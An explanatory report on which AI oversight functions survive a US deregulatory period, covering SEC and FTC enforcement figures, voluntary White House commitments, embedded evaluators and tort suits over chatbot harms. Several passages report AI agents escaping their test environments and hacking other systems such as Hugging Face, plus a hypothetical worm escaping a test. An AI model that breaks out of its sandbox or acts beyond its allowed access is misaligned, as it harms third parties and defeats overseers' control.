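# Which AI oversight functions survive a deregulatory period and which decay

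## What AI oversight does and what deregulation removes

In AI oversight, people outside a company's management check how the company builds, sells and uses artificial intelligence. Government agencies do part of this work under statutes and rules. Courts, investors, insurers, customers, reporters and employees do another part, mostly under laws and contracts that predate AI. Since 2025, the US federal government has made few binding AI rules and has tried to stop states from making their own.

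The answer depends on which job one has in mind, because a country can lose one part of oversight and keep another. Seven jobs, or functions, cover most of the ground:

- Setting standards: deciding how reliably a chatbot must refuse to help someone build a weapon.
- Testing before release: measuring how well a new model can break into computers before the public can use it.
- Detecting harm: noticing that a hiring program rejects older applicants more often than younger ones.
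- Disclosing harm: telling outsiders that a model got out of its test environment.
- Investigating: obtaining a company's internal messages to learn what its managers knew about a danger to children.
- Punishing: fining a company that lied about its product's accuracy.
- Compensating: paying a pedestrian whom a self-driving car has injured.

Few institutions perform every oversight function. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, observed that American and European lawmakers were converging on risk regulation, which makes companies look for dangers and reduce them through impact assessments, audits and tests. These rules act mainly before anyone is hurt and usually offer no remedy to people who are. Kaminski adds that the version common in AI law lacks the feedback that lawsuits provide. Lawsuits can punish and compensate, but only after someone has been harmed.

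Where federal agencies do little, six private checks remain, though each depends on the state for something, even if only the courts. Tort liability lets people sue for compensation when others wrongfully harm them. Securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to tell investors about important risks, and investors can sue over false statements. Insurers choose which AI losses to cover and at what price, so a careless company may pay more or be unable to get cover. Government departments and large firms can write safety requirements into their contracts when they buy AI. Journalists publish information that companies would rather keep quiet. Employees, contractors and former staff report dangers that only insiders can see. There is also one public check, state consumer protection law, which state attorneys general use against unfair or deceptive business practices involving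 AI or any other product.

### Three things called deregulation

People use the word "deregulation" for three different changes, and each leaves a different amount of law standing.

A government may make no new rules while a technology advances, as the federal government has done with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By early December, Congress had three serious frontier bills before it, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None was law, and most measures in the strictest bill, the SAFE AI Act, would take 18 months to start.

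Voluntary commitments replace some of the oversight that deregulation removes. An executive order offered developers a 30-day window to show the government their models before release, but according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), officials gained no authority to approve or block a launch. The administration finalised a framework for testing models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In December, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the pledges are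 voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

The government still has influence over AI companies during deregulation. Hashim and colleagues note that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which suggests that a voluntary review can work much like a permit. Nelson (2026), in *The mirage of AI deregulation*, goes further and calls American AI policy highly interventionist. Nelson argues that the administration steers the industry through investments in private firms, immigration controls and research funding, at the executive's discretion and with little public accountability. A deregulatory period is therefore a time of few or weakly enforced rules. Officials may still have plenty of power over companies, but outsiders cannot easily predict or check how they will use it.

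Repeal and delay are a second route, but a slow one in American law. As *Accountability for Nonenforcement* (Velikonja, 2018) explains, a new statute must pass both houses of Congress, and an agency that wants to revoke one of its own rules must follow the same steps as when adopting one: propose the change, answer public comments, justify the costs and benefits, and defend the result in court. Congress has a shortcut for repealing rules that an outgoing administration issued late in its term, and most of the successful rule-cutting in 2017, President Trump's first year in office, was done this way.

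Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, has roughly the same effect on a state's rules as repeal. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a Democrat and a Republican in Congress proposed a draft in June 2026 that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The three December bills leave stronger state laws in place. President Trump is instead pursuing preemption through his "One Rule" executive order, which he announced in December 2025.

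When enforcement weakens, every rule stays in place but the agency applies the rules less. Velikonja regards this as the quickest of the three, and the hardest to challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to act. The exception is an agency that openly adopts a policy so extreme that it abandons its statutory duty. An agency that cuts enforcement quietly therefore runs less legal risk than one that announces the cut. Under President Reagan, whose administration sought smaller budgets for agencies it disfavoured, enforcement fell by 70 per cent or more at the federal agencies for the environment, workplace safety and equal employment. Deacon (2010), in *Deregulation Through Nonenforcement*, objects mainly to the secrecy, because voters cannot judge a policy they cannot see. A later administration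 can, though, restore enforcement just as quickly.

Repeal and weak enforcement also affect private lawsuits differently. Courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, so repealing the statute deprives injured people who sue of that evidence. Under weak enforcement, they can still use it if they can discover the breach without an agency's help.

### When a precaution pays

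Economists have a simple model of why any of this should affect a company. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace it to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and, after a long silence, to Gary Becker in 1968. A company takes a precaution when the precaution costs less than the expected sanction it avoids:

cost of precaution < chance of having to pay × amount

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot that gives medical advice. Another month of testing would cost $2 million and reveal a fault that will otherwise cause $50 million of injuries. If the victims trace their injuries to the chatbot, sue and win, a court would make the company pay the full $50 million, but the chance of that is only one in ten. The expected sanction is 0.10 × $50 million, or $5 million, so the company runs the test. Now suppose the chance falls to three in a hundred, perhaps because nobody collects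 reports of such injuries any more. Even though the law of damages and the injuries are the same, the expected sanction drops to $1.5 million and skipping the test becomes cheaper.

Even a one in ten chance of having to pay for the harm gives the company much too weak an incentive to prevent it. The company would refuse to spend $20 million on a precaution that prevents $50 million of harm, because it would expect to pay only $5 million in damages. Polinsky and Shavell's remedy is to divide the harm by the chance of paying, which here gives a sanction of $500 million. But the company can't lose more than it owns. If its assets are $30 million, a one in ten chance of losing everything is an expected loss of only $3 million, however large the award. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay in full judgment-proof. The problem is worst for the largest harms, since the damage from a catastrophe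 could exceed the assets of even a very rich developer.

Courts also weaken the incentive to take care when they mistakenly let careless companies off or blame careful ones. Blaming careful companies weakens it because care then protects them less. If the company in the example still faced a 4 per cent chance of paying $50 million after proper testing, the test would lower its expected bill from $5 million to $2 million, a saving of $3 million.

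The "amount" in the formula should include more than the judgment. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out that the threat of long litigation and a settlement can itself shape what companies do. The chance of paying depends largely on whether victims know who injured them. Polinsky and Shavell argue that private suits work well when victims know this, and that society may need public investigators when they do not. AI will produce both kinds of case. A passenger in a crashed robotaxi knows whom to sue, but if a criminal uses a chatbot to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, as van der Merwe and colleagues note.

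### Telling survival from activity

An oversight function survives a deregulatory period if, without help from new rules, it still operates and still changes what companies do. Otherwise it decays. Whether it still operates is fairly easy to check, because one can see whether courts hear cases, insurers sell policies and newspapers print investigations.

The second is harder to apply, and the number of lawsuits, the obvious measure, is a poor one. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains why. If companies expect to pay for the harm they do, they take care, the harm does not happen and nobody sues. An absence of lawsuits could therefore mean that liability is working perfectly or that it is not working at all. In Shavell's example of failure, a harm is certain to occur unless a company prevents it, which would cost a hundredth as much as the harm itself. Suing would cost a victim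 more than the harm did, so no victim sues, the company spends nothing and the harm occurs every time. A large number of lawsuits is also hard to interpret, because victims have a reason to sue whenever they stand to win more than the suit costs them, even when no amount of care would have changed the accident rate.

Better evidence is a dated change in conduct with a reason to link it to the check, such as a company withdrawing a feature under a settlement or adding a test because an insurer demanded one. A comparison with companies that never faced the same pressure is stronger evidence, but rare. Companies' own announcements are somewhat less reliable, because companies may take credit for changes they had already planned.

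The December pledges could meet the first test without meeting the second. Hiring an auditor satisfies the first, but the second depends on what the auditor may see and what happens after a bad finding. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations warned Senate leaders about this weakness in earlier voluntary commitments, which "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026).

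### The case for relying on existing law

Many people who care about preventing harm still think it is wise to have no AI-specific rules, and general law does already cover a good deal. Tort law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, and this duty already applies to AI developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a company whose researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The company could plausibly be liable under existing law, even without an AI statute.

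Weil (2025) also argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that liability handles experts' wide disagreement about the danger of AI better than regulation does. A regulator has to settle on a view of the danger before writing a rule, and may choose a bad one. Liability doesn't require that agreement, because damages are owed only after harm occurs and increase with its size. It also leaves the choice of precautions to the people who know the systems best.

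Markets also give developers some incentive to make their products safe, because users harmed by a product can switch to another. In Shavell's analysis, customers who understood a product's risks perfectly would pay less for a dangerous one, which would give its maker the right incentive without any lawsuits. It is unclear how many customers understand the risks of a language model. Market pressure also doesn't protect third parties, such as someone defrauded by another person's AI agent, and Weil bases much of the case for liability on harm to them.

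Oversight can also produce bad rules. Language models are becoming a main way people produce and take in information, and R Street's *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation* treats state regulation of them as a threat to speech and research as well as to business. Rules can also entrench the companies that are already ahead. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, made this complaint about the unpublished federal testing framework, which large developers had read while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that an industry may find it harder to capture many courts in many states than one central agency, although they concede that rich companies can lobby to change tort law too.

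Supporters of light regulation disagree about lawsuits. Legal scholar Kevin Frazier, as described by Weil, who disagrees with him, favoured a federal moratorium on state AI regulation. Frazier worries that liability rules differing from state to state would burden small developers, that judges lack the expertise to apply them consistently, and that norms around AI are too unsettled for tort law to enforce. Weil, who helped design a liability bill in Rhode Island, replies that the basic principles of negligence vary little between states and that a moratorium would not replace what it removed. The argument that existing law is enough depends on courts staying open to AI cases. Restricting those cases too would mean relying much more on markets, which do least for people who never chose the product.

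The question of how far to rely on existing law predates AI. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* concludes that neither is necessarily better and that using both is generally best. Van der Merwe and colleagues, despite their interest in tort law, would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one, partly because claims can take years to reach judgment and some harms, such as election interference, do not fit easily into a suit for damages. For frontier AI, Shavell's factors conflict. Developers know far more about their systems than any regulator does, which favours liability, but victims may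 be unable to trace the harm, and the worst harms could exceed anything developers could pay, which favours regulation.

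## Which public functions have shrunk since 2025

Federal agencies punish companies much less often than they did in 2024, though they have since begun to investigate the leading AI developers and still test new models. The best figures on the decline in penalties cover every industry and mostly concern matters other than AI. They are still relevant because an AI company that lied to its investors or customers would be subject to the same agencies and general laws.

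### Cases that agencies dropped

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, tracks the federal investigations, lawsuits and settlements against companies that President Trump's administration inherited in January 2025. Its staff compile the list from government records, court papers, securities filings and news reports. In *Deleting Tech Enforcement*, Claypool (2025) counted at least 142 such actions against 104 technology companies. By August 2025, agencies had withdrawn 38 and halted another nine, together a third of the total.

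Most of those 47 actions had little to do with AI. Cryptocurrency firms accounted for 23 and financial technology firms for 11. One action that Claypool lists under AI, an investigation of the staffing company HireArt, was about wage law.

In *Canceled Corporate Enforcement*, Claypool (2026) counted 145 cancelled and 14 frozen enforcement actions across all industries by January 2026, affecting 166 companies. The Justice Department accounted for 53 of the 159 and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for 45. Consumer protection was the most common subject, with 64. The number of companies was already 165 in August 2025, which suggests that agencies dropped old cases in the first six months and then largely stopped.

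The tracker is good evidence that agencies dropped many cases, but weaker evidence of how much enforcement fell. It leaves out the cases the new administration started. Agencies also keep many investigations secret, and, as Claypool acknowledges, some of the listed ones might have ended without charges under any president. Without a similar count for earlier changes of president, it is unclear how many of the 159 are unusual.

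Claypool's estimate that 18 companies escaped $3.1 billion in penalties needs more caution. More than half of it is the difference between the $1.95 billion that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) once sought from the cryptocurrency company Ripple and the final penalty of $125 million. But a judge had already set that penalty in August 2024, under President Biden, and the new SEC dropped an appeal that it might have lost.

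### Two years of fewer SEC cases

New cases are a better measure than dropped ones. The SEC, which polices the sale of shares and what companies tell investors, publishes a count of its new cases every year.

| Fiscal year, ending 30 September | All SEC enforcement actions | Actions against listed companies and their subsidiaries |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 583 | about 80 |
| 2025 | 456 | 56 |
| 2026 | 348 | 16 |

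The 2024 total is from Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's FY 2025 Enforcement Results* (2026). The SEC reported the 2025 total in April (SEC, 2026) and the 2026 total in November (SEC, 2026). The 2026 total was the lowest since 1991, according to a Reuters review. The last column uses a database that New York University runs with the consultancy Cornerstone Research.

SEC cases against listed companies fell fastest. The SEC began only five in the first half of fiscal 2026, the fewest for a first half in at least 16 years (Gilley, Lazur and Schweitzer, 2026, *SEC Enforcement Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries in 1H FY 2026*). The full-year total of 16 was less than half the previous low of 37, set in fiscal 2013 (Randall, 2026, *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins*). The median settlement fell from $4 million to $1 million. If companies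 broke the law as often as before, a violation was about a fifth as likely to lead to an SEC case as it had been two years earlier. Private shareholder suits may make up some of the difference.

Cases against auditors, who check the accounts that investors rely on, also fell. In calendar 2025 the SEC brought 10 accounting and auditing actions, down from 31 in 2024, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors, finalised 37, down from 51. But 2024 was a high baseline. Accounting Today's *SEC and PCAOB enforcement falls sharply* (2026) notes that the board's previous chair, Erica Williams, imposed three quarters of all the penalties in its 23-year history.

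NYU Stern's *SEC Enforcement Actions Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries Drop by 30%* (2025) found that the overall fall in fiscal 2025 was in line with earlier changes of administration. This partly supports the SEC's defenders, who say enforcement always dips at such times. But the timing of the cases was unusual, because the outgoing leadership had started 52 of that year's 56.

A transition should also end, and this dip has lasted too long to be only that. The consultancy Brattle has compared SEC activity with the average for fiscal 2018 to 2025:

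- In the first half of fiscal 2026 the SEC brought 92 actions, 59 per cent below average, according to Brattle's *First Half of FY26 SEC Enforcement Activity* (2026). A government shutdown in October and November 2025 explains part of this.
- In the third quarter, after the shutdown, it brought about 60 against an average of 143.4, or 58 per cent below, as Huffman, Jindra and Johannesson (2026), in *Q3 Numbers Refine Picture Of SEC Enforcement Trajectory*, estimated.
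- September, usually the busiest month, brought 99, but the year as a whole still came out 57 per cent below average, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Actions Drop to Estimated 308 in Fiscal 2026* (2026).

Brattle's total of 308 for the year leaves out some cases that the SEC counts. With the SEC's own figure of 348, the shortfall is closer to half, which is still large. The SEC brought 16 cases against listed companies in the current administration's first full year, compared with 68 in the previous administration's.

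The SEC also says in its defence that it has gone back to pursuing fraud instead of trying to bring more cases. In its April results it disowned 95 cases against firms that had failed to keep staff messages, seven cryptocurrency registration cases and six about who counts as a securities dealer. Previous commissions had brought these since fiscal 2022, and the SEC says that none identified direct harm to investors. Dropping such cases may well be sensible, but even if all 108 had been brought in fiscal 2024, their absence would explain less than half of the fall of 235 actions since then.

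The SEC has a stronger argument when it says that fraud cases can take two years or more to develop. Its chair, Paul Atkins, took office in April 2025, so a real change of focus should begin to show in the results for fiscal 2027. The agency set up a retail fraud group in July 2026 and an accounting fraud unit in August. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC's leaders regard the past year as a starting point and want staff to open more cases that fit their priorities.

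Ordinary fraud enforcement also held up better than enforcement overall. The SEC brought 31 insider trading cases in fiscal 2025, down from 34 the year before, according to Cooley (2026). It also charged the founder of an AI startup with telling investors that software processed customers' orders when contract workers were entering most of them by hand. The SEC still punishes plain lies about AI, but for two years it has punished companies in general much less.

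### The Federal Trade Commission changes direction

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5, the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2024 it announced cases against five companies under Operation AI Comply. According to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, FTC staff described three of them as familiar business-opportunity schemes with AI as the new selling point. The case against Rytr was more ambitious because it penalised a company for selling a writing tool that customers could use to generate fake reviews.

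Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, dissented from the FTC's Rytr order, arguing that the FTC had to prove substantial injury and that a general-purpose tool doesn't become unlawful because somebody might misuse it. By December 2025 Ferguson was chair, and the FTC set the order aside. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, this was the agency's first step under the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told it to review old orders and lift any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block* (2025) counted more reopened FTC orders in 2025 than in any earlier year.

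The FTC has also proposed using Section 5 against some safeguards. In July 2026 it said companies may break the law if they train chatbots to avoid answers that discriminate against particular groups (Rozen and Godoy, 2026, *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*). If the policy takes effect, developers will face some legal risk for taking a precaution that earlier regulators might have praised.

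Then, late in the summer, AI agents that OpenAI had failed to isolate properly hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On 30 September, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which draws on CBS and ABC, the investigation began in the summer. In mid-October, Curi reported for Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that the FTC had demanded documents about recent safety incidents. Curi's source, cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), said that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that the FTC planned to make executives testify.

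The FTC had been cancelling AI orders, but it is now using compulsory powers on the two best-known developers. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, treats this as a turning point, and it is one for investigation. The legal position of FTC chair Ferguson has changed less. He still opposes new laws, and in the Rytr case he objected to acting before anyone had shown an injury. After the Hugging Face attack, the agency could point to an injury. The FTC has become less willing to act on a danger before it causes harm. It can still investigate afterwards, but by mid-October its investigation had led to demands for documents and no charges.

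### Crash reports and model tests

Federal detection of crashes involving vehicle automation has continued, but it has become slower and somewhat narrower. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. A revision that took effect in June 2025 gave them five days instead of one to report a serious crash. It also stopped requiring reports of some driver-assistance crashes whose most serious result was that a car needed a tow. No comparable federal requirement covers chatbots or AI agents, so the public learned of the agents' escapes largely because the developers disclosed them.

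President Trump ended the compulsory part of federal frontier model testing when he took office and revoked a 2023 executive order. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. The Commerce Department kept its testing body, the AI Safety Institute, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and made it the industry's main contact for voluntary tests. The 30-day review window has since given officials another chance to see models before release. The amount of testing has therefore not fallen and may have grown, although developers can now decline to take part.

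### What replaces the rules

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains voluntary commitments, with President Trump. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. The December pledges on outside auditors and internal standards implement the accord.

A company that misses a deadline breaks no AI rule, but Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can enforce the commitments. A company that advertises a safety commitment and ignores it may be deceiving its customers, which Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids.

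That route is narrow. The FTC would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them, which is hard if the promise was vague or concerned a model the company never sold. A first violation of Section 5 usually ends in an order to stop, with fines only if the company disobeys it. A later commission can set the order aside, as one did with Rytr's. The administration could also press a company that broke its promise informally, through the investments and other discretionary powers that Nelson describes, but it could also do nothing.

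Two developers have gone further and let outside evaluators work inside the company. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as employees (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

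These arrangements answer part of a complaint made in January in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) that most outside assessments relied on public information, and that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the rest. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper, and they have an interest in more auditing but also know from experience how access works. The paper ranks audits on four levels of assurance, puts the best current practice at the first, and recommends the second for the leading developers. The second level would mean more access to confidential material and less reliance on what the company tells the auditor.

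Resident evaluators bring developers closer to the second level, but the company still controls a lot. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) assessed how quickly Anthropic's research was speeding up, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That may be true, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some details should stay confidential, but readers of the public version have to rely on METR's judgment for much of the conclusion.

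Evaluators can detect a danger and tell the public something about it, but they cannot fine a company or compensate a victim. No federal law requires either developer to keep them. Brundage and colleagues want a separate body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. That board's caseload fell under new leadership, which suggests that a change of administration could weaken such a body too.

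### Delay and new powers in Europe

The European Union has postponed some AI rules and begun to enforce others. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to its AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Until then, rejected applicants in Europe will have to rely on older discrimination and data protection law, much as Americans would rely on general law.

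Within a week, however, the EU expanded its oversight of general-purpose models. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). American officials have no equivalent AI-specific power.

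The Commission may soon use these powers on the companies the FTC is investigating. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that such tests fall outside the AI Act because it exempts research. The Commission would have to overcome that objection before it could fine anyone, while the FTC would have to fit the same incidents into a law about unfair and deceptive treatment of consumers.

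## Tort lawsuits against AI developers

While federal agencies brought fewer cases, injured people and bereaved families began to sue AI developers in large numbers. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counted more than 20 suits pending against OpenAI alone in June 2026. By December, one judge in San Francisco was handling 33 suits. The plaintiffs rely mostly on judge-made state law. Courts are still hearing these cases, and developers have changed their products while the cases were pending, but it is hard to establish how much of that change the lawsuits caused.

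### From injury to verdict

A plaintiff must first show that the developer owed them a duty to take reasonable care. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so a bystander who was never a customer can sue. Cases are harder when a third person does the harm, because courts usually don't hold the developer liable if it could not have foreseen the misuse. AI experts and developers have warned of misuse so often that this defence may be weak, but judges have a lot of freedom in deciding what was foreseeable. States have disagreed about whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings, and they could disagree about AI too.

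The plaintiff must then show either that the company was careless or that it sold a defective product, such as one with a dangerous design or no warning. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, for example, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026)). California law also lets plaintiffs use a second test for defective design, from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Once they show that a design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps plaintiffs considerably when the developer holds all the test results.

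Plaintiffs can sue over a defect in a chatbot only if it is a product, and OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues thought that most courts would not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical object. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), some judges now ask instead whether a particular feature, such as a warning or a default setting, resembles the design choices that product law already covers. A plaintiff can then proceed without proving that all software is a product.

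Causation is often the hardest step in the chatbot cases. The plaintiff has to show that the injury would not have happened without the carelessness or defect, and that nothing else broke the link between them. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks this link, though they recognise exceptions. If the plaintiff proves causation, the court awards damages for losses such as medical bills, lost earnings and suffering, and can add punitive damages for especially bad conduct.

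In discovery, which takes place before trial, each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. A lawsuit can therefore serve to investigate a developer as well as to compensate a victim. Chambers notes that even a company with a winning legal argument may first have to reveal its design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments. However, much of this material stays confidential, and most viable claims settle. Settlements compensate victims, but other developers learn little from them about what the law requires.

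### How much care is reasonable

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution when

cost of precaution < probability of harm × size of harm

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that pays people's bills. Each year there is a 2 per cent chance that a fault will drain $400 million from customers' accounts, an expected harm of $8 million. Asking customers to confirm large payments would cost $3 million a year and halve the chance, preventing $4 million of expected harm, so the company is negligent if it leaves the step out. Having staff review every payment would remove the remaining 1 per cent chance and prevent another $4 million of expected harm, but it would cost $5 million, so the company does not have to do it.

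Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. It would still add the confirmation step and skip the staff review, because paying an expected $4 million in damages is cheaper than spending $5 million on the review. But the company would bear that $4 million a year, which customers bear under negligence. If the agent earned only $3 million a year after the cost of the confirmation step, strict liability would make it unprofitable and the company would probably withdraw it. Strict liability can therefore affect whether a company releases a risky product, while negligence mostly affects how carefully it does so.

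Courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts could conceivably add frontier AI, but they rarely add new activities. Courts also usually don't apply this rule to dangerous objects that have left the maker's possession. That limit may matter less for a chatbot, which stays on the developer's servers while people use it.

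Few juries could put numbers into Hand's formula for a language model, so they look for other evidence of what a careful company would have done, and voluntary standards become important. If most developers test for a danger before release and one does not, a court will usually count the omission strongly against that developer. The internal standards that six companies promised the White House could become evidence of this kind.

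A developer that follows industry practice can still be liable, though. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for sailing without working radios, which few tugs then carried, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. There is also a risk that developers will respond by promising less, because plaintiffs can measure a company's conduct against a precise published safety commitment much more easily than against a vague one.

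### The chatbot cases

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversation with one of Character.AI's chatbots. Lawyers in the case call it the country's first wrongful death suit against an AI company, in a petition attached to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. The companies agreed to settle this and several similar cases in January 2026, on undisclosed terms, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and judges elsewhere don't have to follow it.

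Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that OpenAI had chosen not to block conversations about self-harm, although it blocked requests for copyrighted material (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). Their *First Amended Complaint* accuses OpenAI of bad design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence, so they would still have a negligence claim if the court decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. OpenAI replied that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025)).

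In February 2026, the Superior Court of California combined Raine with eleven other cases against OpenAI. The company supported the move, and Matthew Raine and one other plaintiff opposed it. Coordination spares the courts from deciding the same questions a dozen times, and families can share the cost of reviewing huge quantities of documents. But the order also paused all twelve cases, including Raine, the earliest, until a new judge took over, and it barred discovery motions in the meantime.

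*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four more individuals sued on a single day in October, and also describes a class action over children's data. Two of the new plaintiffs say months of conversation with ChatGPT made them psychotic, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* profiles another, a father in Lebanon whose 15-year-old son died in April. The 33 cases are now before Judge Ethan Schulman, and whether ChatGPT is a product remains a central dispute, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

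Coordinating cases in one state court does not stop related suits elsewhere. One of the twelve cases concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Soelberg's estate sued in federal court over his own death. Judge Richard Seeborg denied OpenAI's request to halt that suit because he found "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle everything in it (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). The two courts may therefore reach different conclusions about the same conversations.

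The Florida State University case tests whether a developer owes any duty to strangers. A gunman killed two people and wounded six on the campus in April 2025. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the victims, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman in federal court in May 2026 (Agraz 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT*). State authorities had already disclosed that ChatGPT gave the gunman information relevant to the attack (Martin, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). OpenAI says that its chatbot gave factual answers available across the internet and did not encourage anything illegal (ABC News, *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for bot helping plan a mass shooting*).

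OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plan and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi answers that constitutional free speech protections do not cover the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A ruling that OpenAI had no duty would be a serious setback for other victims of chatbot users, since it would end such cases before discovery.

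### What the companies changed

Both developers made their chatbots safer for teenagers after the lawsuits began, but other pressures were growing at the same time.

| Change | Date | What else had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI announces new protections for minors | October 2024 | Garcia had sued within the previous day |
| OpenAI introduces parental controls | September 2025 | The Raines had sued a month earlier, with wide press coverage; the FTC had sent questions to several chatbot companies |
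| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | November 2025 | More families had sued; Judge Conway had ruled; the FTC had sent questions; senators had proposed a ban |
| OpenAI removes its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT | February 2026 | The court had just combined the twelve cases, many of them about this model; OpenAI said few people still used it |
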